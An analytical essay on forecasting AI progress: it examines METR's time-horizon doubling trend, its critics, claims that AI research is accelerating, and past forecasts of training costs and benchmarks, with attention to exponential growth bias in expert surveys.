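Much of the remaining gap may come from whose working time is measured. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. METR bases its horizons on the working times of people without special knowledge of the task, so a two-hour task on its scale could take an OpenAI researcher 10 or 20 minutes. Naam puts this difference at up to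 tenfold, which would still leave a three- or fourfold gap.

A constant ratio between benchmark and real-work horizons, however large, does not change the doubling time. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would reach any given level about 20 months after the benchmark. Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

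OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, the share of tasks its agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. We can use METR's logistic formula to convert these shares into rough 50% horizons. If the typical task lengths in the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October. It therefore doubled every five months, which is slower than METR's recent readings but faster than its long-run trend.

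On the same two curves, the 80% horizon is 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which would be a doubling time of about 19 months. The agents improved much more on long tasks than the formula implies they did on short ones, so the curve flattened and its 80% point barely moved. This second calculation is shaky because it extends the curves to tasks far shorter than those in either group, and changing a success rate by two percentage points changes the resulting doubling time a lot. Still, it suggests how Naam can find slow growth in data that OpenAI presents as a rapid advance. On METR's tasks, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at both success rates (204 and 207 days).

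METR has some evidence that its trend also holds for messier work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work harder, such as novelty and changing circumstances. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar pace on messier and less messy ones. In its note, METR also warns against several interpretations that Naam attacks. It says that a company can't necessarily hand AI tasks as long as its time horizon, because some work needs success rates of 98% or more. It also says that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over.

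The November update was somewhat closer to the critics' view. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it found continued exponential growth on some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from one point in time, so they show a gap but can't yet show whether it is growing.

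Naam's argument is therefore stronger against using METR's horizon to measure how much research AI can do today than against the horizon's doubling time. His growth comparison covers only four months, about one doubling at METR's recent pace, and OpenAI changed its method between its two reports. If another year of company data shows the same slow growth, an expert asked about real research work should stop using METR's rate.

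### Whether the curve has already bent

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in February 2026 that an S-curve fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential. The S-curve they fitted to the horizons of 15 leading models had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had been slowing for eight months by then. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

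The comparison favours the S-curve because of how Ge and colleagues measured error. They fitted the curve to the horizons themselves, while METR fits the logarithms of the horizons. On a logarithmic scale, a factor-of-two error counts equally for every model. On an ordinary scale, that error is only a couple of seconds for GPT-2, while a 10% error for o3 is 11 minutes. Their fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, which are too few to locate a ceiling. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

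Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation for the growth, in which a model's horizon is the product of two abilities that each follow an S-curve. The basic ability of language models grew first and reached its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, in November 2024. By then developers had begun training models to reason step by step before answering, and this second ability grew fast enough to keep the horizon rising. The product looks roughly exponential as long as a new S-curve starts when the last one flattens. They put the second inflection point in June 2026 and expected progress to level off afterwards unless another breakthrough of similar size arrived.

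Scott Alexander replied in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that the next model to come out had already overtaken the S-curve. METR's measurements support this. The S-curve's ceiling is twice its level at the bend in June 2025, so if the best horizon then was a little above o3's 110 minutes, the ceiling would be about four hours. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The two-part model also did badly, because its forecasts until July 2026 were nearly the same as those of METR's long-run exponential, and Opus 4.6 was well above both.

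Alexander accepts that growth must slow eventually but objects to assuming that it will slow just when someone is looking, an error he also finds in solar projections. For someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend, he recommends Lindy's law, which predicts that the trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which gives the trend another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

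But the result of this rule also depends on when the trend is taken to have started. Alexander got 22% by dividing the next two years by the nine years the trend would then have lasted. The faster trend that started around 2024 was a little over two years old when he wrote, so the same rule gives it a 46% chance of ending within two years. Lindy's law therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that growth will continue than to the claim that it will continue with a doubling time of 89 days.

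Ge and colleagues' forecast was wrong, but their point about breakthroughs still holds. An expert like Chloe could build on it, though Alexander would want to see her own estimates of data-centre growth and improvements in algorithms.

### Whether doublings will get faster

A constant doubling time may also underestimate growth. If AI models help researchers build the next models sooner, each doubling could take less time than the one before. METR's note also argues that the time horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential, because an AI that could do anything people can do would have an infinite time horizon.

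Suppose the horizon's first doubling takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, the horizon grows 64-fold in two years. If each takes 10% less time than the last, it grows about 400-fold, and if each takes 10% more, about 30-fold. With the 10% reduction, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon at that point. According to METR's note, there is little data on how much each doubling time will differ from the last, and changing this assumption in the AI Futures Project's model can move the arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

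The best evidence that the pace is already rising comes from Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and reported on 5 November 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their central finding that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase, and saw no clear obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about that.

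If five index points still equal one doubling of the 80% horizon, index growth 1.9 times as fast would cut a four-month doubling time to about two months. Faisal reports a much longer doubling time of 3.6 months from the November update. The difference may come from which models each analysis includes. Thezvi notes that the public models alone can support the view that the pace has hardly changed, and that the acceleration is clear only when METR adds models that Anthropic hasn't released.

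Several caveats apply. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reservations, including that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look like an acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. METR, which saw the internal data, was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but other kinds of spending could still be.

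An expert could reasonably give some weight to a doubling time well below three months. But combining the 89-day window with a further 1.9-fold acceleration would be a mistake, since both may reflect the same recent models.

### What to show an expert

A survey that gives a single doubling time for horizons, such as three or seven months, encourages answers near that figure. If the answers cluster there, researchers can't tell whether the experts agree with METR or stayed close to the number they were shown. Leaving the figure out isn't clearly better, because experts will remember different versions of it. Even news reports confuse these versions, as when Newsroom America writes that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, when the original figure was about seven.

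*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, presents the trend better. It fits one line to models since 2019 and another to models since 2023, leaving out horizons above 16 hours, which METR considers unreliable. It extends both lines to horizons of a working day, week, month and year, and shows the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of 10,000 resamples. It states that these ranges reflect variation between models, not uncertainty in METR's tasks. It also checks the trend by fitting it to older models only and comparing the result with newer ones.

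A survey could do the same with three windows, starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024, and give the number of models in each. It should print each model's horizon and interval beside its point on the chart, since many people misread logarithmic axes. The survey's notes should list the limits of the data. People measured few of the longest tasks, which is the most important limit for experts forecasting METR's published figure. The horizon applies to software tasks a computer can score. Horizons on real research work appear much shorter, which is the most important limit for experts forecasting the automation of research.

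Showing several windows can still anchor experts' answers, and experts may simply pick the middle one. To measure this effect, the organisers could ask for a doubling time before and after showing the data. An expert like Ben, who had an outdated rate in mind, should move towards the measured figures, which is an improvement. The organisers could also randomly assign which window appears first, which would take almost no extra effort. If experts who see different windows first end up with very different answers, those answers mostly reflect the choice of window.

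## AI forecasts compared with what happened

Most AI forecasts that have come due gave a level or a date, so the growth rate behind them has to be calculated. The best source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on catastrophic risks who took part forecast in teams, exchanged arguments and wrote down their reasons. One question asked how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Spending can keep doubling for a long time, and the forecasts ran decades ahead, so exponential growth bias could have caused large errors.

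### Growth rates behind the spending forecasts

Nobody in the tournament had to state a growth rate. Rose Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* (2023), inferred rates from the levels. Participants had given five figures for each date, from a low one with a 5% chance of being too high to a high one with a 5% chance of being too low. Hadshar took each group's median low figure for 2024 and for 2050 and calculated the steady growth that connects them:

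growth rate = (2050 level / 2024 level)^(1/26) – 1

She calculated annual growth rates from the low figures, then from the high ones. The superforecasters' low figure rises from $10 million to about $50 million over 26 years, or 6.4% a year. Their high figure rises from $70 million to about $1 billion, or 11% a year. The experts' low figure grows by 5.7% a year and their high figure by 19.5%.

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model, which estimates when AI might transform the economy, assumed growth of 34–91.4% a year. Putting the superforecasters' figures for spending and algorithmic progress into the model moves its median date from 2036 to 2065. Spending growth accounts for more of the shift than any other input.

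The ranges aren't directly comparable. Epoch's range describes uncertainty about the growth rate itself, while Hadshar's pairs low starting levels with low ending levels and high with high. Other pairings give faster growth, but even the superforecasters' fastest, from their low figure for 2024 to their high figure for 2050, is only about 19% a year.

The 26-year span is a bigger problem. If spending grew by 91.4% a year from $35 million, the superforecasters' median for 2024, it would reach about $750 trillion in 2050, several times the world economy's current annual output. Growth that fast has to slow before then, so the average growth rate to 2050 should be lower than the current trend.

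This difficulty mostly doesn't affect the forecasts for 2030. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then a grantmaker in AI safety, and the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that the superforecasters and experts expected the largest run of 2030 to cost around $100–180 million. The experts' median for 2024 was $60 million. If the lower 2030 figure is the superforecasters' and the higher one the experts', both groups expected costs to grow 19–20% a year between 2024 and 2030, which is still well below Epoch's range.

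### What spending and compute did

Training costs had been growing much faster than that for years. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) found that costs for the very largest models grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

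Much of that growth came before the tournament, so we compare GPT-4 with Grok 4 to see what happened afterwards. Hadshar cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in August 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million. The table applies each growth rate to GPT-4's cost over the 35 months between those dates.

| Assumed growth in spending | Doubling time | $50 million becomes |
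|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 6.4–11% a year | 7 to 11 years | $60–68 million |
| Experts, 5.7–19.5% a year | 4 to 13 years | $59–84 million |
| Epoch's model, 34–91.4% a year | 13 to 28 months | $117–332 million |
| Trend since 2016, 140% a year | 9.5 months | $643 million |

The $490 million estimate implies growth of about 120% a year, above Epoch's entire range and somewhat below the trend since 2016. Both cost estimates are uncertain, but that uncertainty is far too small for the tournament's rates to have been right.

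The superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for the end of 2024 was probably already too low when they submitted it. In 2025, Grok 4 cost three to five times what the two groups expected for 2030, and more than the superforecasters' median of about $300 million for 2050. The superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply a doubling time of 8.4 years, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

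The tournament's superforecasters also expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years. Together, the two forecasts imply that the compute a developer could buy for the largest run would double every 2.8 years, or grow by 29% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for the training compute of leading language models. Over three years, compute would grow 125-fold at that rate, compared with roughly twofold at the forecast rate. Some of the gap arises because the tournament question was about the retail price of chips, while large companies pay less and can run chips for longer.

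Recent data on single training runs are scarce. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. Grok 4 had already reached that level a year earlier, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in mid-2026. The record may not have risen during that year, or developers may not have disclosed larger runs.

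A lack of money doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows total compute spending growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include the cost of running models for customers, so they don't show what any one training run cost.

### A straight line in dollars

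Hadshar reports that some teams believed training costs had been stable at around $10 million for the previous few years. With that figure as the starting point, the superforecasters' median forecasts look very much like straight-line projections of exponential growth.

| Period | Expected spending | Growth rate per year | Amount added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to end of 2024 | $10 million to $35 million | 78% | $11.5 million |
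| End of 2024 to end of 2030 | $35 million to $100 million | 19% | $10.8 million |
| End of 2030 to end of 2050 | $100 million to $300 million | 6% | $10 million |

The growth rate falls sharply while the yearly increase hardly changes. Ana would produce the same pattern by adding about $11 million every year. If the group had kept to the growth rate it expected between 2024 and 2030, its median for 2050 would have been about $3.3 billion.

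This is the most suggestive sign of exponential growth bias in any scored AI forecast, but it isn't proof. The medians for different dates may come from different people, so perhaps no individual predicted a straight line. People also like round numbers, which can fall on a straight line by chance. Someone like Chloe, who expected fast growth followed by a long plateau, could also have given the same three levels.

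The teams' written reasons partly explain their forecasts. Hadshar found that many forecasters estimated the current cost and then applied a "modest multiplier". This method neither adds a yearly amount nor compounds a yearly rate. Those who forecast higher spending tended to work backwards from what a technology company or a government megaproject could afford.

Some forecasters' reasons show Ben's error. One team misjudged the recent trend, thinking costs had been stuck at $10 million. Others used such old data on the price of computing that they unknowingly predicted future prices higher than those already available.

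Other forecasters gave reasons similar to Chloe's for expecting slower growth. One team calculated that if an earlier, much faster trend continued, spending would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the largest companies' entire budgets. The team was right that such a trend couldn't last. Others expected a shortage of training text, cost-cutting at technology companies, or better algorithms that would make expensive runs unnecessary. Each of these reasons was testable, but spending kept rising quickly.

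Another tournament question was how much more efficient the training of image classifiers would become compared with AlexNet, an influential model from 2012. Efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years. At least one team compounded this rate correctly, calculating that it would bring a further 8.7-fold gain in four years and 222-fold in ten. Teams with forecasts at or below the median assumed that the pace would slow, and one team argued that such a rate "is often very hard to sustain".

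The assumed rate of improvement was also too low. A 44-fold gain in seven years is a factor of 1.7 a year, but a study published in December 2022, after the tournament closed, estimated that image models had historically improved by a factor of 2.5 a year (0.4 orders of magnitude). Over ten years, the higher rate gives a projected gain 45 times larger, even if forecasters compound both rates correctly.

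Discussion made some of the spending forecasts less accurate. A reader who looked up the details for Cotra and Piper's post noted that the experts started far above the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts after exchanging arguments, while the superforecasters raised theirs by less. Persuasive arguments for a slowdown, or deference to the superforecasters' reputation, explain this better than bad mental arithmetic does, because the experts lowered their forecasts after months of discussion.

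### Benchmark scores

The best-known failures of AI forecasting concern test scores. In mid-2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind about two benchmarks, MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and MATH, which consists of school competition problems. According to Piper and Cotra, the superforecasters who took part expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, and it reached 68%. They expected the best MATH score to rise from about 7% to 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but it reached 50%.

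Steinhardt himself had expected even lower scores on MATH. His forecasts were much more accurate the following year, when the July 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that AI progress again exceeded the forecasts. On four AI questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts had given them 24.6%. Both groups were most surprised that AI systems reached gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and AI experts 8.6%.

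These forecasts failed, but there is no correct compounded answer to compare them with, because a percentage score can't keep doubling. When a score follows an S-shaped path, linear extrapolation gives forecasts that are too low while the score is speeding up and too high once it nears its ceiling. MATH scores rose by 43 percentage points in about 17 months, and continuing to add points at that pace would have given a forecast above 100% within another two years.

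Scores on small sets of questions also move in jumps. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast that the best score in 2026 on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, a score the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030. But a reader pointed out that the set had 15 problems, of which the previous best models had each solved one. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts underestimated the model, but a difference of four problems is weak evidence of how they extrapolate growth.

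The tournament's climate questions are more useful, because they include a quantity that can multiply. The median superforecaster expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. They captured 0.01 million, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual figure. The same tournament's forecasts of AI spending were far too low, so a general failure to imagine fast growth can't explain both errors.

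The forecasters also gained little from their judgement about when trends would change. Individuals didn't beat an algorithm that simply continued the current trend, and the median of the group's forecasts didn't clearly beat it either. The institute cautions that such algorithms did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen.

### Low forecasts from people who used doubling times

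Cotra's method is much clearer in a forecast she made in January 2026. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) explains how she predicted METR's highest 50% time horizon for the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. At the long-run pace of slightly under two doublings a year, the horizon would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40 hours.

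By February, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra noted that the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. She no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours.

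| Cotra's figure for the end of 2026 | Time horizon | Implied doubling time from Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile, January | 15 hours | 254 days |
| Median, January | 24 hours | 178 days |
| 80th percentile, January | 40 hours | 134 days |
| New guess, February | over 100 hours | under 93 days |

Cotra's arithmetic was sound, and she did not expect growth to slow. Her January median implied a doubling time close to METR's long-run figure of 196 to 207 days. Her 80th percentile almost matched the 131 days for models since 2023, and her February guess matched the 89 days for models since 2024. Like Ben, she chose the slower rate, but with more justification, because the evidence for a faster one was still ambiguous at the time.

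She may have overcorrected. Faisal reported, at third hand from METR's November update, that recent models can complete tasks about a working week long. If that is right, the horizon is around 40 hours, which is 0.7 doublings above her January median but at least 1.3 doublings below her February guess.

Another forecaster erred partly because he expected a slowdown. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that its author had expected AI progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025. After Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's latest coding models all exceeded his expectations, he came to expect progress in 2026 to be considerably faster than in 2025. He also raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to a little under 30%.

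The largest mistake he admitted was about the level of AI ability. He had expected 50% time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now put the ratio at around 20. That gap is 2.3 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the 3.5-month doubling time he gives for 2025. Asking him for a growth rate on METR's tasks would not have revealed this mistake.

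### Forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development and far surpassing people within a few years. The project later estimated that actual progress had been roughly 65–75% as fast as the scenario predicted. At 70% of the predicted pace, a development predicted to take 12 months would take about 17.

A grade of 70% of the predicted pace can mean a larger error in levels. If the scenario predicted that a quantity would grow eightfold, or three doublings, then 70% of that pace gives 2.1 doublings, or 4.3-fold growth, which is about half the predicted level. *AI 2027* predicted too fast a rate, the opposite of Ben's error, and plainly didn't extrapolate in straight lines.

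Cotra has also overestimated training costs. In 2020 she expected a $1 billion training run by 2025. She became less confident of this in 2022, but in a 2023 post she and Piper again called it probable. The $490 million for Grok 4 is about one doubling below her forecast, whereas the superforecasters' medians, which imply about $40 million for mid-2025, were more than three and a half doublings too low. A secret run could have cost more, as Cotra thought likely when she made the original forecast.

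A 2025 survey had more mixed results. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast from 413 people was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Some forecasters who did well overall were too optimistic about particular tests. Jonas Vollmer, who came 10th, overpredicted SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who came 16th and 41st, overpredicted RE-Bench, which tests AI on machine learning research.

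Benchmark scores are weak evidence about exponential growth bias, whether forecasters overpredicted or underpredicted them. Revenue is more informative because it can multiply, but the survey's scores can't show whether forecasters underpredicted it because they extrapolated linearly or because they expected slower growth.

The respondents chose to take part, and their median date for AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task was 2030, so they probably followed AI more closely than most experts do. Those who expected such AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. If the second group gave later dates because they tended to extrapolate linearly, their revenue forecasts should have been noticeably worse than the first group's, but the published summary doesn't give each group's accuracy by question.

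### No direct test

No published experiment appears to have tested AI forecasters for exponential growth bias. In a comment on Cotra and Piper's post, one reader blamed the tournament's spending forecasts on experts who don't appreciate rapid exponential growth. Another blamed groupthink among superforecasters, and the scores fit either explanation.

The Forecasting Research Institute could look for the bias by reanalysing data it already has. Each participant who answered the spending question gave spending levels for three dates, so a reanalysis could show how many participants' forecasts rose by a roughly constant number of dollars per year, and whether those participants had also written that they expected growth to slow. Straight-line forecasts from people who expected the trend to continue would be strong evidence of the bias.

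A proper test would also ask forecasters a question with a stated growth rate, such as how large a $50 million training budget becomes after eight years of 60% annual growth (about $2.1 billion). Researchers could then check whether the forecasters who guess too low also give lower forecasts of actual spending.

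## Surveys that asked AI experts for rates

Hadshar had to calculate the tournament's growth rates from levels because participants hadn't been asked for rates. A few surveys have asked AI experts about speed directly, but they measured very different things, from a research field's progress towards human ability to the growth of the American economy.

### How far a field has come in 20 years

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, returned to a conference in his old field. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he describes asking researchers with 20 years' experience how far their field had moved towards human-level ability in that time, and whether progress had noticeably accelerated. He kept asking at talks and workshops until 2017 and collected answers from about 15 experts. He wanted them to judge each field as people had defined it 20 years earlier,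 because a definition written afterwards would favour whatever had worked.

Most answers were 10% or less. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing. Boi Faltings said that constraint solving had passed human ability more than 20 years before. Hanson concluded that, at current rates, human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

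AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, turned each answer into a date:

years remaining = years observed / fraction covered – years observed

If an expert answers that AI progressed 5% of the way to human-level AI in 20 years, the remaining 95% would take another 380 years at the same rate. For someone who answered in 2012, that is 372 years from 2020, which is also the median in AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*.

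The formula is linear because it assumes that a field covers the same distance every year. Suppose instead that ability starts at 1 and doubles every five years. After 20 years it is 16, a gain of 15. If that gain is 5% of the distance to human ability, human ability is 301, and the field reaches it in another 21 years rather than the 380 the formula gives. Even if ability doubles only every 20 years, the field reaches human ability in another 68 years.

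Hanson gave the experts no scale for distance, so whether dividing is a mistake depends on what they meant by it. If they meant 5% of the doublings needed, 380 years is correct for steady exponential growth. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that people may use different scales for the two questions, and may not think of steady exponential growth as acceleration. An expert who had watched ability double every five years could then honestly answer "5%, no acceleration", and the formula would be off by more than 350 years.

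The answers on acceleration also changed over time. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, with updates to 2017) lists three reports of steady progress, all from 2012, and four of acceleration, all from 2014 or later. Three of the four experts who reported acceleration told Hanson that it had come in the last five years or less, so a 20-year average hides it.

### The same question for machine learning researchers

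AI Impacts put a similar question to machine learning researchers in its 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and how long they had worked there. They then estimated how much the area had progressed since they started, as a fraction of the total progress needed from that point for software to have roughly human-level ability at the area's tasks.

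AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 responses, leaving out people who said their area had already reached human level. The same linear formula gave a median date of 2056, but the result depended heavily on respondents' experience.

| Time in the field | Respondents | Median date for human-level ability |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years (also counted above) | 8 | 2162 |

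AI Impacts suggests that most progress may have been recent, or that newcomers may overrate it. But newcomers and veterans may have given much the same fraction. If we guess that a newcomer has 5 years' experience and a veteran has 22, a newcomer whose answer leads to 2044 must have said about 15%, and a veteran whose answer leads to 2162 must have said about 13%.

People might give a fairly small percentage whatever period they are judging. If so, their answers contain little information about speed. But exponential growth would produce the same pattern, in which case the answers are sound and the linear formula is wrong. For example, if ability doubles every three years, the last 10 years contain about 90% of the progress of the last 20, so someone with 20 years of experience has seen only slightly more progress than someone with 10.

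When asked directly, the 2016 respondents gave a median of 40 years until a 50% chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which also gives 2056. The match is limited evidence that the two answers are consistent, because 67% of respondents had said that progress in their area was accelerating and the formula ignores this. Including the acceleration would have made the derived date earlier than the direct one. The fraction question was also about one research area, while the direct question was about every task.

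Direct answers also vary with the wording of the question. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that in the 2023 survey the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the automation of all occupations. A derived date that matches one of these medians will therefore be far from the other.

AI Impacts repeated almost all the 2016 questions in 2022 and 2023, but its comparison of derived and direct dates uses only the 2016 answers. The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports 2,778 respondents. It also asked what rate of AI progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, but that question measures a preference, not a forecast.

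### The chance of a threefold speed-up

In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters judged whether AI progress would become three times as fast. The measure of progress was effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a new model is trained with twice as much compute as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

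The forecasters estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would require at least as many doublings in a third of the time. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in six years, and a threefold speed-up would mean growth of a thousandfold a year.

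This question is easy to misread. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, the next two years would add 99 times as much as the previous six, with no change in the growth rate. A forecaster who compared the amounts added instead of the growth factors would think the threshold will almost certainly be passed. METR saw signs in participants' written reasons that some had understood the concepts differently than it intended, though it doesn't identify this mistake specifically.

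The median expert gave a threefold speed-up a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Assuming that AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the median expert put the chance at 20.5% and the median superforecaster at 18%. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the disagreement. Nearly all the change was in the superforecasters' median, so the experts either expected such systems already or thought they would make little difference to the pace.

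The probability an expert gives for passing one threshold doesn't show what rate of progress they expect. An expert who answers 20% may expect no speed-up at all, or may expect progress to become twice as fast. Asking about several thresholds, such as 1.5, 2 and 3 times the old pace, would reveal more.

METR calls the results only suggestive. On several questions the participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude, which makes some of the averages fragile. METR also says that the eight experts don't represent AI experts in general. It invited them for their experience in technical research or in forecasting AI, and one had a doctorate in computer science. With so few people, replacing one or two could noticeably change the median.

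### Doubling times as inputs to a model

The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimate doubling times and use a computer model to convert them into dates, so nobody has to compound growth by intuition. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. They weighed METR's long-run estimate of about 7 months against its shorter estimates for recent models and for SWE-bench Verified. Someone who trusts only the long-run trend can rerun the model with 7 months.

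The group later moved to a median of 5.5 months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate to 4 months and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. They cited the faster trend on METR's larger task set, new models that had kept to that trend, and their own further analysis of the data. Both were forecasting the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

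Besides shortening the doubling time, Kokotajlo reduced the 80% horizon that he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. Starting from an 80% horizon of one hour and counting 2,000 working hours a year, reaching three years of work would take 12.6 doublings, or roughly 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 at the new one. Lowering the target to one year would shorten that by about another 6 months.

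The model also has to specify whether later doublings get easier or harder. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that it would shrink and 10% that it would grow. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. In their model, a shrinking doubling time meant that each doubling took 10% less time than the last, and a growing one that each took 10% more. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes q times as long as the one before:

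time for n doublings = T × (1 – q^n) / (1 – q)

When q is 1, the time is n × T. The table starts from a horizon of one hour and a first doubling that takes four months. Its targets include the bottom, middle and top of Lifland's 80% range for the horizon that a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone, would need on METR's tasks.

| Target, in working time | Doublings | Each 10% shorter | Constant | Each 10% longer |
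|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.3 | 1.8 years | 2.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 year | 11.0 | 2.3 years | 3.7 years | 6.2 years |
| 10 years | 14.3 | 2.6 years | 4.8 years | 9.7 years |
| 1,200 years | 21.2 | 3.0 years | 7.1 years | 22 years |

The effect is large because q applies again at every step. If the first doubling takes four months, the fifteenth takes about four weeks if each is 10% shorter than the last, and 15 months if each is 10% longer. The required horizon hardly matters if doublings keep getting shorter, since raising it from 10 years to 1,200 adds less than five months, but the same change adds twelve years if they keep getting longer. An expert who gives only a doubling time of four months has therefore left out an assumption that can matter more than the doubling time.

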